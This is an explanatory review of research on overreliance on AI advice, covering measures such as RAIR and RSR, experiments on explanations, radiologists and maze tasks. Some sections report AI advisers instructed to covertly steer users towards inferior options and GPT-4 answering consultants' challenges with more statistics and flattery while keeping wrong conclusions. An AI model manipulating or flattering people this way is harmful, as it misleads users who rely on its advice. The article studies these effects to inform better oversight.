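# Explanations, cognitive forcing and other measures against overreliance on AI advice

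## What overreliance is and how experiments measure it

Overreliance on AI advice means following an AI system's recommendation when the recommendation is wrong. It can occur wherever an AI system recommends and a person decides. For example, a radiologist might see a computed probability of disease next to an X-ray, a loan officer a predicted risk of default, or an engineer the steps an AI agent proposes. The person can accept or override the recommendation and is responsible for the result. Employers and regulators often keep a person in that position to catch the AI's mistakes.

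In experiments, people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes than this arrangement assumes. Explanations do not reliably help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, reduced overreliance with cognitive forcing functions, which are steps added at the time of decision to interrupt quick judgment and make people think the case through. Whether such a reduction is an improvement depends on what else changed and on what the experimenters counted as overreliance.

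### The basic measures

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines reliance as the behaviour of following or overriding AI recommendations, and distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude towards the system as a whole. People can distrust a system and follow it anyway because they are short of time, or trust it in general and reject its answer on a case they know well.

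The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of right recommendations that they reject. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. Someone who accepts every recommendation from an AI that is right 90% of the time will do well on average, but their overreliance rate is 100%.

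The error recovery rate is the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the person ends with the correct answer. If a task has only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one produces the right one, so recovery and overreliance add up to 100%. With more options, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and still pick another wrong one, so recovery can be lower than the rate of rejection.

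Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It is a proposed cause of overreliance, so researchers can't count it directly and must infer it from behavior, for example when people abandon a correct answer after seeing a wrong recommendation, or do worse with the aid than without it.

Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. To test for it, an experimenter must measure the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues use a weaker definition, which requires only that the final decisions be more accurate than those of the AI alone.

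The average effect of AI advice can hide differences between the people who receive it. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had volunteers on a citizen-science platform judge from video clips whether blood was flowing or stalled in vessels in mouse brains. Novices improved with AI advice but remained less accurate than the AI. Highly proficient volunteers typically stayed as accurate as before or improved. The advice had the most varied effect on volunteers who were about as accurate as the AI, helping some and hurting others.

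### Why one rate is never enough

Suppose an AI gives correct advice in 80 of 100 cases. A reviewer accepts 95% of the correct advice and corrects 15% of the errors. The reviewer then decides correctly in 76 of the cases where the AI was right and 3 of the cases where it was wrong, or 79 in all. The AI alone would have been correct in 80, so the review makes the result slightly worse.

If a countermeasure raises recovery to 40% but lowers acceptance of right advice to 88%, accuracy falls to 70.4 + 8 = 78.4%. On a task with two possible answers, overreliance also falls, from 85% to 60%, which on its own would look like a clear success. Experimenters should therefore always report both rates.

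The arithmetic assumes that rejecting right advice leads to a wrong answer. This holds when each case has one correct answer and rejecting the advice means choosing a different one. It may not hold when several answers are acceptable, or when the person sends the work back and later gets the same right answer. A needless rejection then wastes time but may not reduce accuracy.

Written generally, if the AI is right with probability p, and the person accepts right advice at rate a and recovers from errors at rate r, then

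accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

and the person improves on the AI alone only if (1 − p) × r is larger than p × (1 − a). With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a percentage point of acceptance is worth four points of recovery. The reviewer who accepts 95% of right advice has to recover from more than 20% of errors to be of any use to overall accuracy, and the one who accepts 88% has to recover from more than 48%. The requirement gets harsher as the AI improves. If it is right in 95 cases of 100, a reviewer who rejects just 5% of its right advice needs a recovery rate above 95%.

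This counts all mistakes as equally bad, which they often are not. The countermeasure reduces the number of errors the reviewer lets through from 17 to 12, but raises the number of correct recommendations the reviewer rejects from 4 to 9.6. If letting an error through is at least 1.2 times as bad as a needless rejection, the countermeasure reduces the total harm. Readers need both rates to make this calculation.

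Overall accuracy also doesn't show that the reviewer became much better at telling good advice from bad. Before the countermeasure, the reviewer accepted 95% of right advice and 85% of wrong advice, a gap of 10 points. Afterwards the gap was 28 points. Accuracy fell anyway because the reviewer also rejected more advice overall, and most of the advice was right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formally separates how much people rely on advice from how well they tell cases apart. It defines reliance as the probability of following the recommendation, and calculates the loss from relying too much or too little separately from the loss from failing to tell cases apart. Its benchmark is a perfectly rational decision-maker doing the same task.

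The trade-off also appears in real data. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI acting as devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether the AI performed well or badly.

### How experiments are set up

The simplest design, called concurrent, shows the case and the AI's advice together and records a single decision. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that this resembles most workplaces, since few jobs require an independent decision before the AI's answer appears. But researchers can't tell whether the advice influenced the decision, because a person who gives the same wrong answer as the AI might have given it anyway.

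The main alternative has three steps. The person answers alone, then sees the advice, then may revise. Psychologists developed it to study human advisers, and Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built on it a pair of measures that many later studies have adopted. They look only at cases where either the first answer or the advice is right, but not both:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) takes the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the right answer.
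- Relative self-reliance (RSR) takes the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.

A person who always told right advice from wrong would score 100% on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 online participants who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. RSR was about 72%, so participants usually kept their right answers when the AI's advice was wrong. RAIR was only about 30%, so when participants were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answers about 70% of the time. A second group also saw the words that had most influenced the AI's prediction. Their RAIR was higher, at about 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and their RSR did not differ significantly. Average trust ratings were nearly identical in the two groups (4.45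 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the difference in behaviour.

The AI in that experiment was 86% accurate on the task, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews each participant saw so that it was wrong on half of them. Experimenters can hardly avoid planting errors in some way. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a participant who works through 20 cases sees one error on average, which is too few to estimate a recovery rate. Experimenters therefore either select cases the AI really got wrong, as here, or script the advice and present it as an AI's.

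When researchers plant errors in the AI's advice, the final accuracy they measure doesn't reflect a real workload. In the hotel study, the reviews were selected so that the AI was right on 50% of them, and the group shown highlighted words reached 56.3% with the AI's help. That is better than the AI alone and so meets Schoeffer and colleagues' definition of complementarity. But it is not significantly better than the 53.9% the same people reached unaided, so Schemmer and colleagues concluded that there was no complementary performance. Frequent errors may also make people warier than they would be in a job where one recommendation in fifty is wrong. If so, recovery rates measured in the laboratory are too high for such a job.

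The three-step design has a bias because people tend to anchor on their first answer, which may account for part of the stubbornness that Schemmer and colleagues observed. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's is also a possible countermeasure against overreliance, so participants in a three-step experiment have already had a treatment that most users of AI advice never get.

For tasks where the answer is a number, such as a price or a probability, researchers use the weight of advice:

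weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 45 has moved 5 of a possible 20, a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first guess. It also doesn't measure whether the move was wise. If the true figure is 60, the person should have moved much further, but if it is 42, they were closer before seeing the advice. Researchers therefore have to calculate the weight separately for good and bad advice to draw conclusions about overreliance.

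### One behaviour, several numbers

Even studies with the same design use different denominators to calculate overreliance. Suppose a person judges 100 two-option cases, and the AI is wrong in 20 of them. Working alone, the person gets 12 of those 20 right, but switches to the AI's wrong answer in 6 of those 12 after seeing it. In the other 8, the person initially makes the same mistake as the AI and keeps that answer. In the 80 cases where the AI is right, the person initially disagrees with it in 24, which brings the total number of initial disagreements to 36. Four defensible calculations give four different figures for this person's overreliance.

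| What the experimenter counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, out of all wrong advice | 14 / 20 | 70% |
| Right first answers abandoned for wrong advice, out of right first answers that met wrong advice (1 − RSR) | 6 / 12 | 50% |
| Right first answers abandoned for wrong advice, out of all initial disagreements | 6 / 36 | 17% |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of all cases | 14 / 100 | 14% |

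The 8 shared mistakes account for the difference between 70% and 50%. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because the AI only confirmed what the person already thought, and they see an ethical difference between misleading someone and failing to correct them. The exclusion is harder to accept for an organisation that employs the reviewer as a safeguard, because an uncaught error does the same damage whether the AI misled the reviewer or confirmed the reviewer's own mistake.

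Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found no agreement on how to measure it. Ten only checked whether people accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The remaining two used what the review calls the dominance view, which judges reliance by whether the AI's influence made the decision better or worse than the person's first answer. Under that view, a person who switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance", which the other two approaches would classify as appropriate reliance.

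Many studies also report two simpler measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes alongside RAIR and RSR. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Neither accounts for whether the AI was right, so a rise in either can be good or bad.

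Thirteen of the 22 studies reported a figure for overreliance, but only eight reported one for underreliance. The review lists Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on cognitive forcing in the first group but not the second. In the 100-case example, this would mean reporting recovery but not acceptance of right advice. Readers therefore have to use other figures, such as overall accuracy, to judge whether cognitive forcing also made people reject more right advice.

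The studies are also narrow. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Nearly all the tasks were classification with a known right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI often produces output with no fixed right answer and may need different measures, which few researchers have tried to develop.

### Why people accept wrong advice

There are two competing accounts of overreliance, and they imply different remedies. One draws on dual-process theories of thinking, which Daniel Kahneman made widely known in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). These theories distinguish quick, automatic judgment based on rules of thumb from slow, effortful analysis. On this account, people settle on a rule such as "the system is usually right" and apply it without examining each recommendation. An explanation from the system can then strengthen the rule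 even if nobody reads it closely, because people take its presence as a sign of competence. The remedy would be to interrupt the quick judgment.

In the rival account, people choose whether to accept advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the benefit of getting the answer right. Raees and Papangelis connect this to research on mental effort, which finds that people value a reward less when they have to think hard for it. They give the example that people will check an email to their boss with some care, but not the sentiment of a tweet.

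The hotel-review experiment shows how little people can gain by checking the AI's advice. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct answer. If the AI were wrong one time in five and a careful check caught half of its errors, each check would earn only 1.2 cents on average, even if it never led anyone to reject correct advice. Few people would spend a minute checking for that amount, which seems reasonable. On this account, overreliance should fall if checking becomes easier or correct answers become more valuable. A pause that doesn't make checking easier should do little to reduce it.

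The two accounts are hard to separate because they overlap. A person may adopt the rule that the system is usually right because checking has seldom been worth the effort, and may then apply the rule without weighing that effort again. Most findings of overreliance fit either account. Experiments are more informative when they change only the effort that checking takes, or when they force a pause without changing that effort.

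### The contrary case: radiologists who underuse AI

Experts can rely on AI too little, although most research on countermeasures starts from the worry that people rely on it too much. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an image classifier published in 2019. They scored the readings against the averaged judgment of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the classifier alone was more accurate than 78% of the participants, and the best possible combination of radiologist and classifier would have been even more accurate. Yet access to the predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, and it slowed them by about 4%.

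The radiologists did respond to the classifier. With its prediction on the screen, the gap between their estimate and the classifier's shrank by 18%. To find out whether this was enough, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight each source of evidence received, using log-odds (the logarithm of the probability that disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent):

log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from one's own reading)

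Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b and d both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologists' own reading. For example, a radiologist might put the chance of disease at 30% and then see an AI result that is four times as likely if disease is present as if it is absent. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the correct probability is 63%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would arrive at about 40%.

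Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. They use "automation bias" for the reverse, giving the AI's evidence more weight than one's own. This definition is narrower than the term's usual meaning.

Giving the AI too little weight does not fully explain the radiologists' results. A person who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up better off, and the radiologists were sometimes worse off with the AI. The predictions helped when the classifier was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to a second error. The classifier and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so much of their evidence overlaps, but the radiologists treated it as if it came from separate sources. A radiologist can therefore give the AI too little weight in general and still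 be misled by it on a particular case.

Offering some participants a chance at a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. This result doesn't fit well with the cost-benefit account, although professionals reading X-rays may already have been trying about as hard as they could.

These radiologists already gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and a countermeasure that only made them more sceptical would reduce that weight further. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, given how the radiologists behaved. Most cases were best left to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI's help.

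## How explanations raise acceptance of wrong advice

Researchers in explainable AI try to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. One of their main hopes is that explanations will help people judge when to rely on the AI. A doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation should be able to tell when they are poor and override the AI. Early experiments seemed to support this. In tasks as different as medical diagnosis, trivia and spotting fake reviews, people made more accurate decisions when the AI's recommendations came with explanations.

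Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these experiments the AI alone did better than the people it was helping. In a study of fake hotel reviews by Lai and colleagues, for example, people judged 51% of reviews correctly on their own and about 75% with an AI and its explanations, but the AI alone got 87%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy. An explanation that only makes the AI more convincing would then look like a success, just as one that helps people spot errors would.

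### Bansal and colleagues' experiment

To tell these apart, Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. Each of their 1,626 crowd workers judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered four-option logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). In pilot studies, unaided people got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions right. The AI got 84% right on each set of reviews and 65% on the LSAT questions.

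The pay scheme discouraged participants from just copying the AI. In the review tasks, they earned 5 cents for each right answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for getting more than 90% right or $1 for more than 95%. Someone who always copied an AI that was right 84% of the time would not earn a bonus. Participants also learned after each item whether their answer was correct.

One group worked without the AI. A baseline group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, meaning its estimated probability of being right. The remaining groups saw the answer, the confidence and one of three kinds of explanation:

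- Top-1 explanations gave reasons for the AI's answer only. In the review tasks these were highlights over the words that had counted most towards it, and in the LSAT task a short written argument.
- Top-2 explanations also gave reasons for the AI's second choice.
- Adaptive explanations gave reasons for one answer when the AI was confident and for two when it was not.

No automated method could produce reasonable arguments for the LSAT questions, so the researchers wrote the arguments themselves, partly from a test-preparation book. For the reviews, they also tested whether better explanations would help more, using adaptive explanations with highlights that one researcher had chosen by hand.

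Every group that received the AI's advice was more accurate than both the unaided people and the AI alone, which is called complementary performance. But adding explanations to the AI's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy further. On beer reviews, unaided people scored 82%, the confidence group 89% and the top-1 group 88%. The hand-chosen highlights did no better than the automatic ones, but 70% of the people who saw the hand-chosen ones on beer reviews rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

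On beer reviews and LSAT questions, top-1 explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but these opposite effects were not visible in the overall scores. In the review tasks, the AI was right 84% of the time, so accepting one percentage point more of the right advice makes up for accepting 5.25 points more of the wrong advice. An explanation can therefore make people much worse at catching errors without changing their overall accuracy.

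The result for wrong advice depends on few items, no matter how many people judged them. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 50 reviews in each set and on 7 of the 20 LSAT questions.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw top-1 explanations were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less. One participant described giving up on the AI's advice after two wrong answers. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the book-review participants reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. This account is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. It also fits poorly with their remark that the AI's errors overlapped with people's own errors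 more on book reviews than on the other tasks.

The adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, as the researchers had intended, but accuracy did not improve significantly. People who doubted the AI still had to find the right answer themselves. The AI was also highly confident in one of its eight errors in each set of reviews, so the explanation for that error gave reasons for only one answer.

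### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

Bansal and colleagues interpreted their results as overreliance. To separate the damage from following the AI too often from the damage from following it in the wrong cases, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* considers the cases in which the person and the AI disagree, and compares four scores:

- B is the score that the real person achieved.
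- R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer.
- Rm is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but can choose the best cases in which to do so.
- R₀ is the score from following the AI every time or the person every time, whichever is better.

The two losses are then

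reliance loss = (R − Rm) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / (R − R₀)

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 40 two-option cases, and the AI is right in 24 of them. The person follows the AI in 20 of those 24 cases and in 8 of the other 16, and so gets 28 right answers. Always following the AI would give 24 right answers, and a perfect decision-maker would get all 40. Someone who had to follow the AI 28 times, as this person did, could get at most 36, by following it in all 24 cases where it is right and in 4 where it is wrong. The reliance loss is the gap between 40 and 36, and the discrimination loss is the gap between 36 and 28. As shares of the 16-answer gap between perfect decisions and always following the AI, these losses are 25% and 50%. This person follows the AI too often, but loses twice as many right answers by misjudging when to follow it.

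Guo and colleagues applied this method to Bansal's LSAT data. Participants in every condition followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss came from poor discrimination, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. The main calculation assumes that the ideal decision-maker can learn from the data which answer is better in each individual case, which tends to inflate the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a coarser standard and reached the same conclusions.

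These participants therefore needed help to tell which advice was wrong, and a countermeasure that made them accept less advice, whether right or wrong, would have helped them little.

Guo and colleagues also argue that an explanation would be worthless to an ideal decision-maker, who has already extracted everything useful from the case and the recommendation, because the explanation is derived from those two things. If that is right, an explanation can only help real people by making it easier to do what they could in principle do without it.

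### Clinicians and a deliberately biased AI

Crowd workers have little training and little at stake, so professionals might use explanations better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial in the medical journal JAMA. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

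The clinicians saw predictions from an ordinary AI model in some cases and from a deliberately biased one in others. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction. The biased models' heatmaps could highlight areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which gave an attentive clinician a reason to be suspicious.

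| AI shown | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73%. The biased predictions considerably lowered accuracy, and the heatmaps did not significantly reduce this effect, nor did they increase it. The trial is therefore evidence that explanations can fail to protect professionals from wrong advice, but not that they make professionals more likely to accept it.

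In a more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that combined several kinds of input. Written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (95% confidence interval 0% to 33%). Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when they saw the advice broken down. Explanations did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice, but the researchers warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

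Explanations therefore don't always increase overreliance. They probably do so when people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, are persuaded by its content, or read it instead of examining the case.

### Explanation as a sign of competence

An explanation can make people more likely to accept AI advice even when it gives them no good reason to. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, which Guo and colleagues also reanalysed, some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlighted words. Participants who saw random highlights accepted the verdict more often than those who saw none. Genuine highlights raised acceptance further, so the content also mattered.

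Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, which makes the question more pressing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive such explanations were. They recruited 320 people online to make 20 predictions each. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half whether a student passed a class. All saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt. One group saw only the prediction. Three others also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

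People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar effect, of borderline significance. Reliance was lower with extremely persuasive explanations, nearer the level without any. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

Marusich and colleagues then separated right predictions from wrong ones, an analysis they had not planned. People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. With explanations, however, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, and this gap narrowed. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern for beer reviews and LSAT questions.

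Explanations may have affected accuracy even though the experiment found no change. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people accept 5 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong advice, their accuracy rises by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

These results fit the idea that people take an explanation as a sign of competence, since a plain paragraph was enough to raise reliance and persuasive language didn't raise it further. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people may have found the reasons in the neutral explanations convincing. The extremely persuasive explanations also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. Participants received a flat $5, so they had little financial reason to check the advice.

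The JAMA trial found no sign that heatmaps made clinicians more likely to accept the biased predictions. This counts against the idea that any explanation raises acceptance by making an AI seem competent. Clinicians may be less impressed by a heatmap than crowd workers are by highlighted text or a fluent paragraph.

Other evidence on fluent explanations is also weaker than it first appeared. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2026 that people recovered from fewer AI errors when they saw explanations than when they saw a confidence figure. But the differences in error recovery were not statistically significant in the team's revised analysis, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026).

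### Explanation as persuasion

An explanation may also work as an argument. If so, its content matters, and people would probably accept advice more often when the argument is more convincing, even if the advice is wrong.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals submitted to a social-impact competition. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some also saw a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI advice were 19% more likely than those without to make the decision the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They followed the AI more when the rationale was more persuasive and more consistent across the judging criteria.

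The recommendation itself probably caused most of the increase in agreement. According to a summary by the consultancy Okoone, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, evaluators who never saw the AI's verdicts agreed with them 54% of the time, while both groups that saw them, with or without rationales, agreed about 75% of the time. The rationales made a difference mainly when the AI recommended rejection. Evaluators with rationales rejected more proposals that a panel of four experts would have advanced, and advanced fewer that the panel would have rejected. Whether this is a bad trade depends on how harmful each mistake is. For an organisation looking for unusual ideas, rejecting a good one may be much worse than giving a weak one a second look.

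The two versions of the study differ on whether AI advice with rationales improved decisions. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI advice outperformed the evaluators working alone, and rationales brought no further improvement. In a newer version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only the recommendations without rationales improved decisions. In both versions, rationales increased compliance without improving quality. However, the study measured quality by agreement with the expert panel, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded.

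When an evaluator suspects a mistake and asks a chatbot to justify its answer, the reply may only make the same answer more persuasive. In an experiment described in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a business problem with a correct answer. About 60% went back and forth with the model throughout the task, challenging its output and asking it to check its work, but its confident justifications still convinced some of them to accept wrong answers. The 14% who used the model only for selected parts of the task and kept control of the analysis were the most accurate.

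Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a closer analysis of 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts. When consultants challenged GPT-4's conclusion, it first responded with more statistics supporting that conclusion. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but typically kept the conclusion. The consultants questioned the output as careful reviewers should, but the answers came from the same system they were checking.

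The researchers' catalogue of GPT-4's tactics doesn't show how often the tactics worked. The consultants also chose their own way of working, so the most accurate group may have contained better analysts. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may respond to challenges differently.

In all of these experiments, the AI made errors, but nobody had instructed it to mislead. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025; final version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, September 2026) tested AI advisers with a hidden aim. The 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. The researchers gave each decision four options and designed one to be the best. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser over at least ten turns,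 and rated them again.

A neutral adviser had instructions to serve the user's interests. A second had a hidden instruction to steer the user towards a particular inferior option. Its prompt offered 100 points if the user ended up preferring that option, 50 for another inferior option and none for the best one. A third had the same aim, along with a set of established psychological influence tactics.

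Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that a participant would prefer an inferior option by roughly five to eight. The shift reached 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. Most participants still found these advisers helpful. In the financial scenarios, 87% said so of the adviser with only a hidden aim and 79% of the one with added tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. Some participants said unprompted that they suspected an ulterior motive.

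The added tactics did not reliably make the adviser more effective. Marusich and colleagues likewise found no benefit from more persuasive wording. Both results suggest that what an adviser argues for can matter more than its rhetorical technique. An honest explanation of a wrong answer may reveal the mistake because it includes the faulty step, but an adviser that is aiming for the wrong answer can leave out anything that would reveal the mistake.

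Sabour and colleagues measured preferences in hypothetical scenarios, and the advisers also had the participants' personality profiles. No group received the bad recommendation without a conversation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the recommendation. It shows that sustained advice can move people towards a worse choice while they remain satisfied with the adviser.

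### Explanation as a substitute for reading the case

People may also accept wrong advice because they read the explanation instead of the case and so never see the evidence against the advice. This can happen even when they don't find the AI especially competent or its argument especially good.

Some of Bansal and colleagues' participants described doing this. Among those who mentioned using the explanations, 27% in the beer-review task and 32% in the book-review task said the highlights helped them read faster. Only 17% in these tasks said they used the highlights to check the AI's reasoning. Suppose a review begins with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI wrongly classifies it as positive. It highlights the praise, and a reader who skims the highlighted words may miss the complaint. Top-2 explanations would highlight the complaint too, making it harder to miss.

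In the LSAT task the explanations were extra text, so they couldn't shorten the reading in the same way. But when the AI was wrong, top-1 explanations made people less accurate on this task too. Perhaps participants read the argument instead of working through the logic themselves. Only 2% of those who mentioned using the LSAT explanations said they had used them to check the AI. Checking was also harder on this task, where a question took about a minute to answer, compared with about 17 seconds for a review. This fits the cost-benefit account, in which people check less when checking takes more effort.

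Lane and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about screening proposals. In the passage that Wright quotes, they attribute the loss of correct overrides to rationales "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". This combines two of the possible mechanisms, persuasion and a lack of checking. Either could cause the other, and the number of overrides alone can't show which came first.

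Eye tracking offers a more direct measure. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used it to test a system that gave advice on nurses' shift plans, with and without explanations. With explanations, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to decide on, but neither their acceptance of the advice nor their confidence changed significantly. An experiment with both eye tracking and planted errors would be needed to show whether the people who look least at the case they are deciding on are also the ones who miss the mistakes.

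## When explanations help people catch errors

Most of the explanations in the experiments described so far gave people no quick way to check whether the AI was right. To check a written argument for an LSAT answer, for example, a person more or less has to work through the question. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why such explanations failed to reduce overreliance. They argue that an explanation will help when it makes checking the answer much easier than working it out. The effort and time that checking takes is called the verification cost.

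### The maze experiments

The cost-benefit account treats this as a choice between relying on the AI and engaging with the task, either by solving it or by checking the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues put the model in words, but a simplified version of it says that checking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × s × v > c

where p is the probability that the AI is right, s is the chance that a check leads the person from a wrong answer to the right one, v is the value of a right answer and c is the cost of checking. A good explanation lowers c and may raise s, and a bonus raises v. A more accurate AI makes checking less worthwhile, so the explanation has to make it cheaper still.

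To test the model, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 crowd workers. In each, participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

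The first experiment varied the difficulty of the mazes. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Explanations that drew the route reduced overreliance on hard mazes but made no difference on easy ones, which people could solve quickly anyway. The researchers had expected a reduction on medium mazes too but did not find one. The explanations also raised accuracy on hard mazes, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

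The second experiment varied how hard the explanation was to follow. Some participants got the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze. On both medium and hard mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the drawn route. They did about as well as people who saw no explanation. This is some evidence against the idea that people treat any explanation as a sign of competence. If they did, the written directions should have increased overreliance.

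In a small exploratory experiment, the researchers made the AI's mistakes as obvious as they could. For 16 people the drawn route stopped when it hit a wall, and for another 15 it turned blue beyond the wall. Nobody in the second group accepted a wrong suggestion, but each person saw only three, so the result rests on about 45 decisions. It's also unclear how a real system could mark its mistakes this way, because software that can tell where its own route crosses a wall could reject the route without asking a person. The experiment does suggest that people seldom accept an answer once they know it is wrong.

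The fourth experiment varied the reward on hard mazes. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. The drawn route again reduced overreliance, and its effect was more than twice as large as that of the higher reward on the scale of the statistical models.

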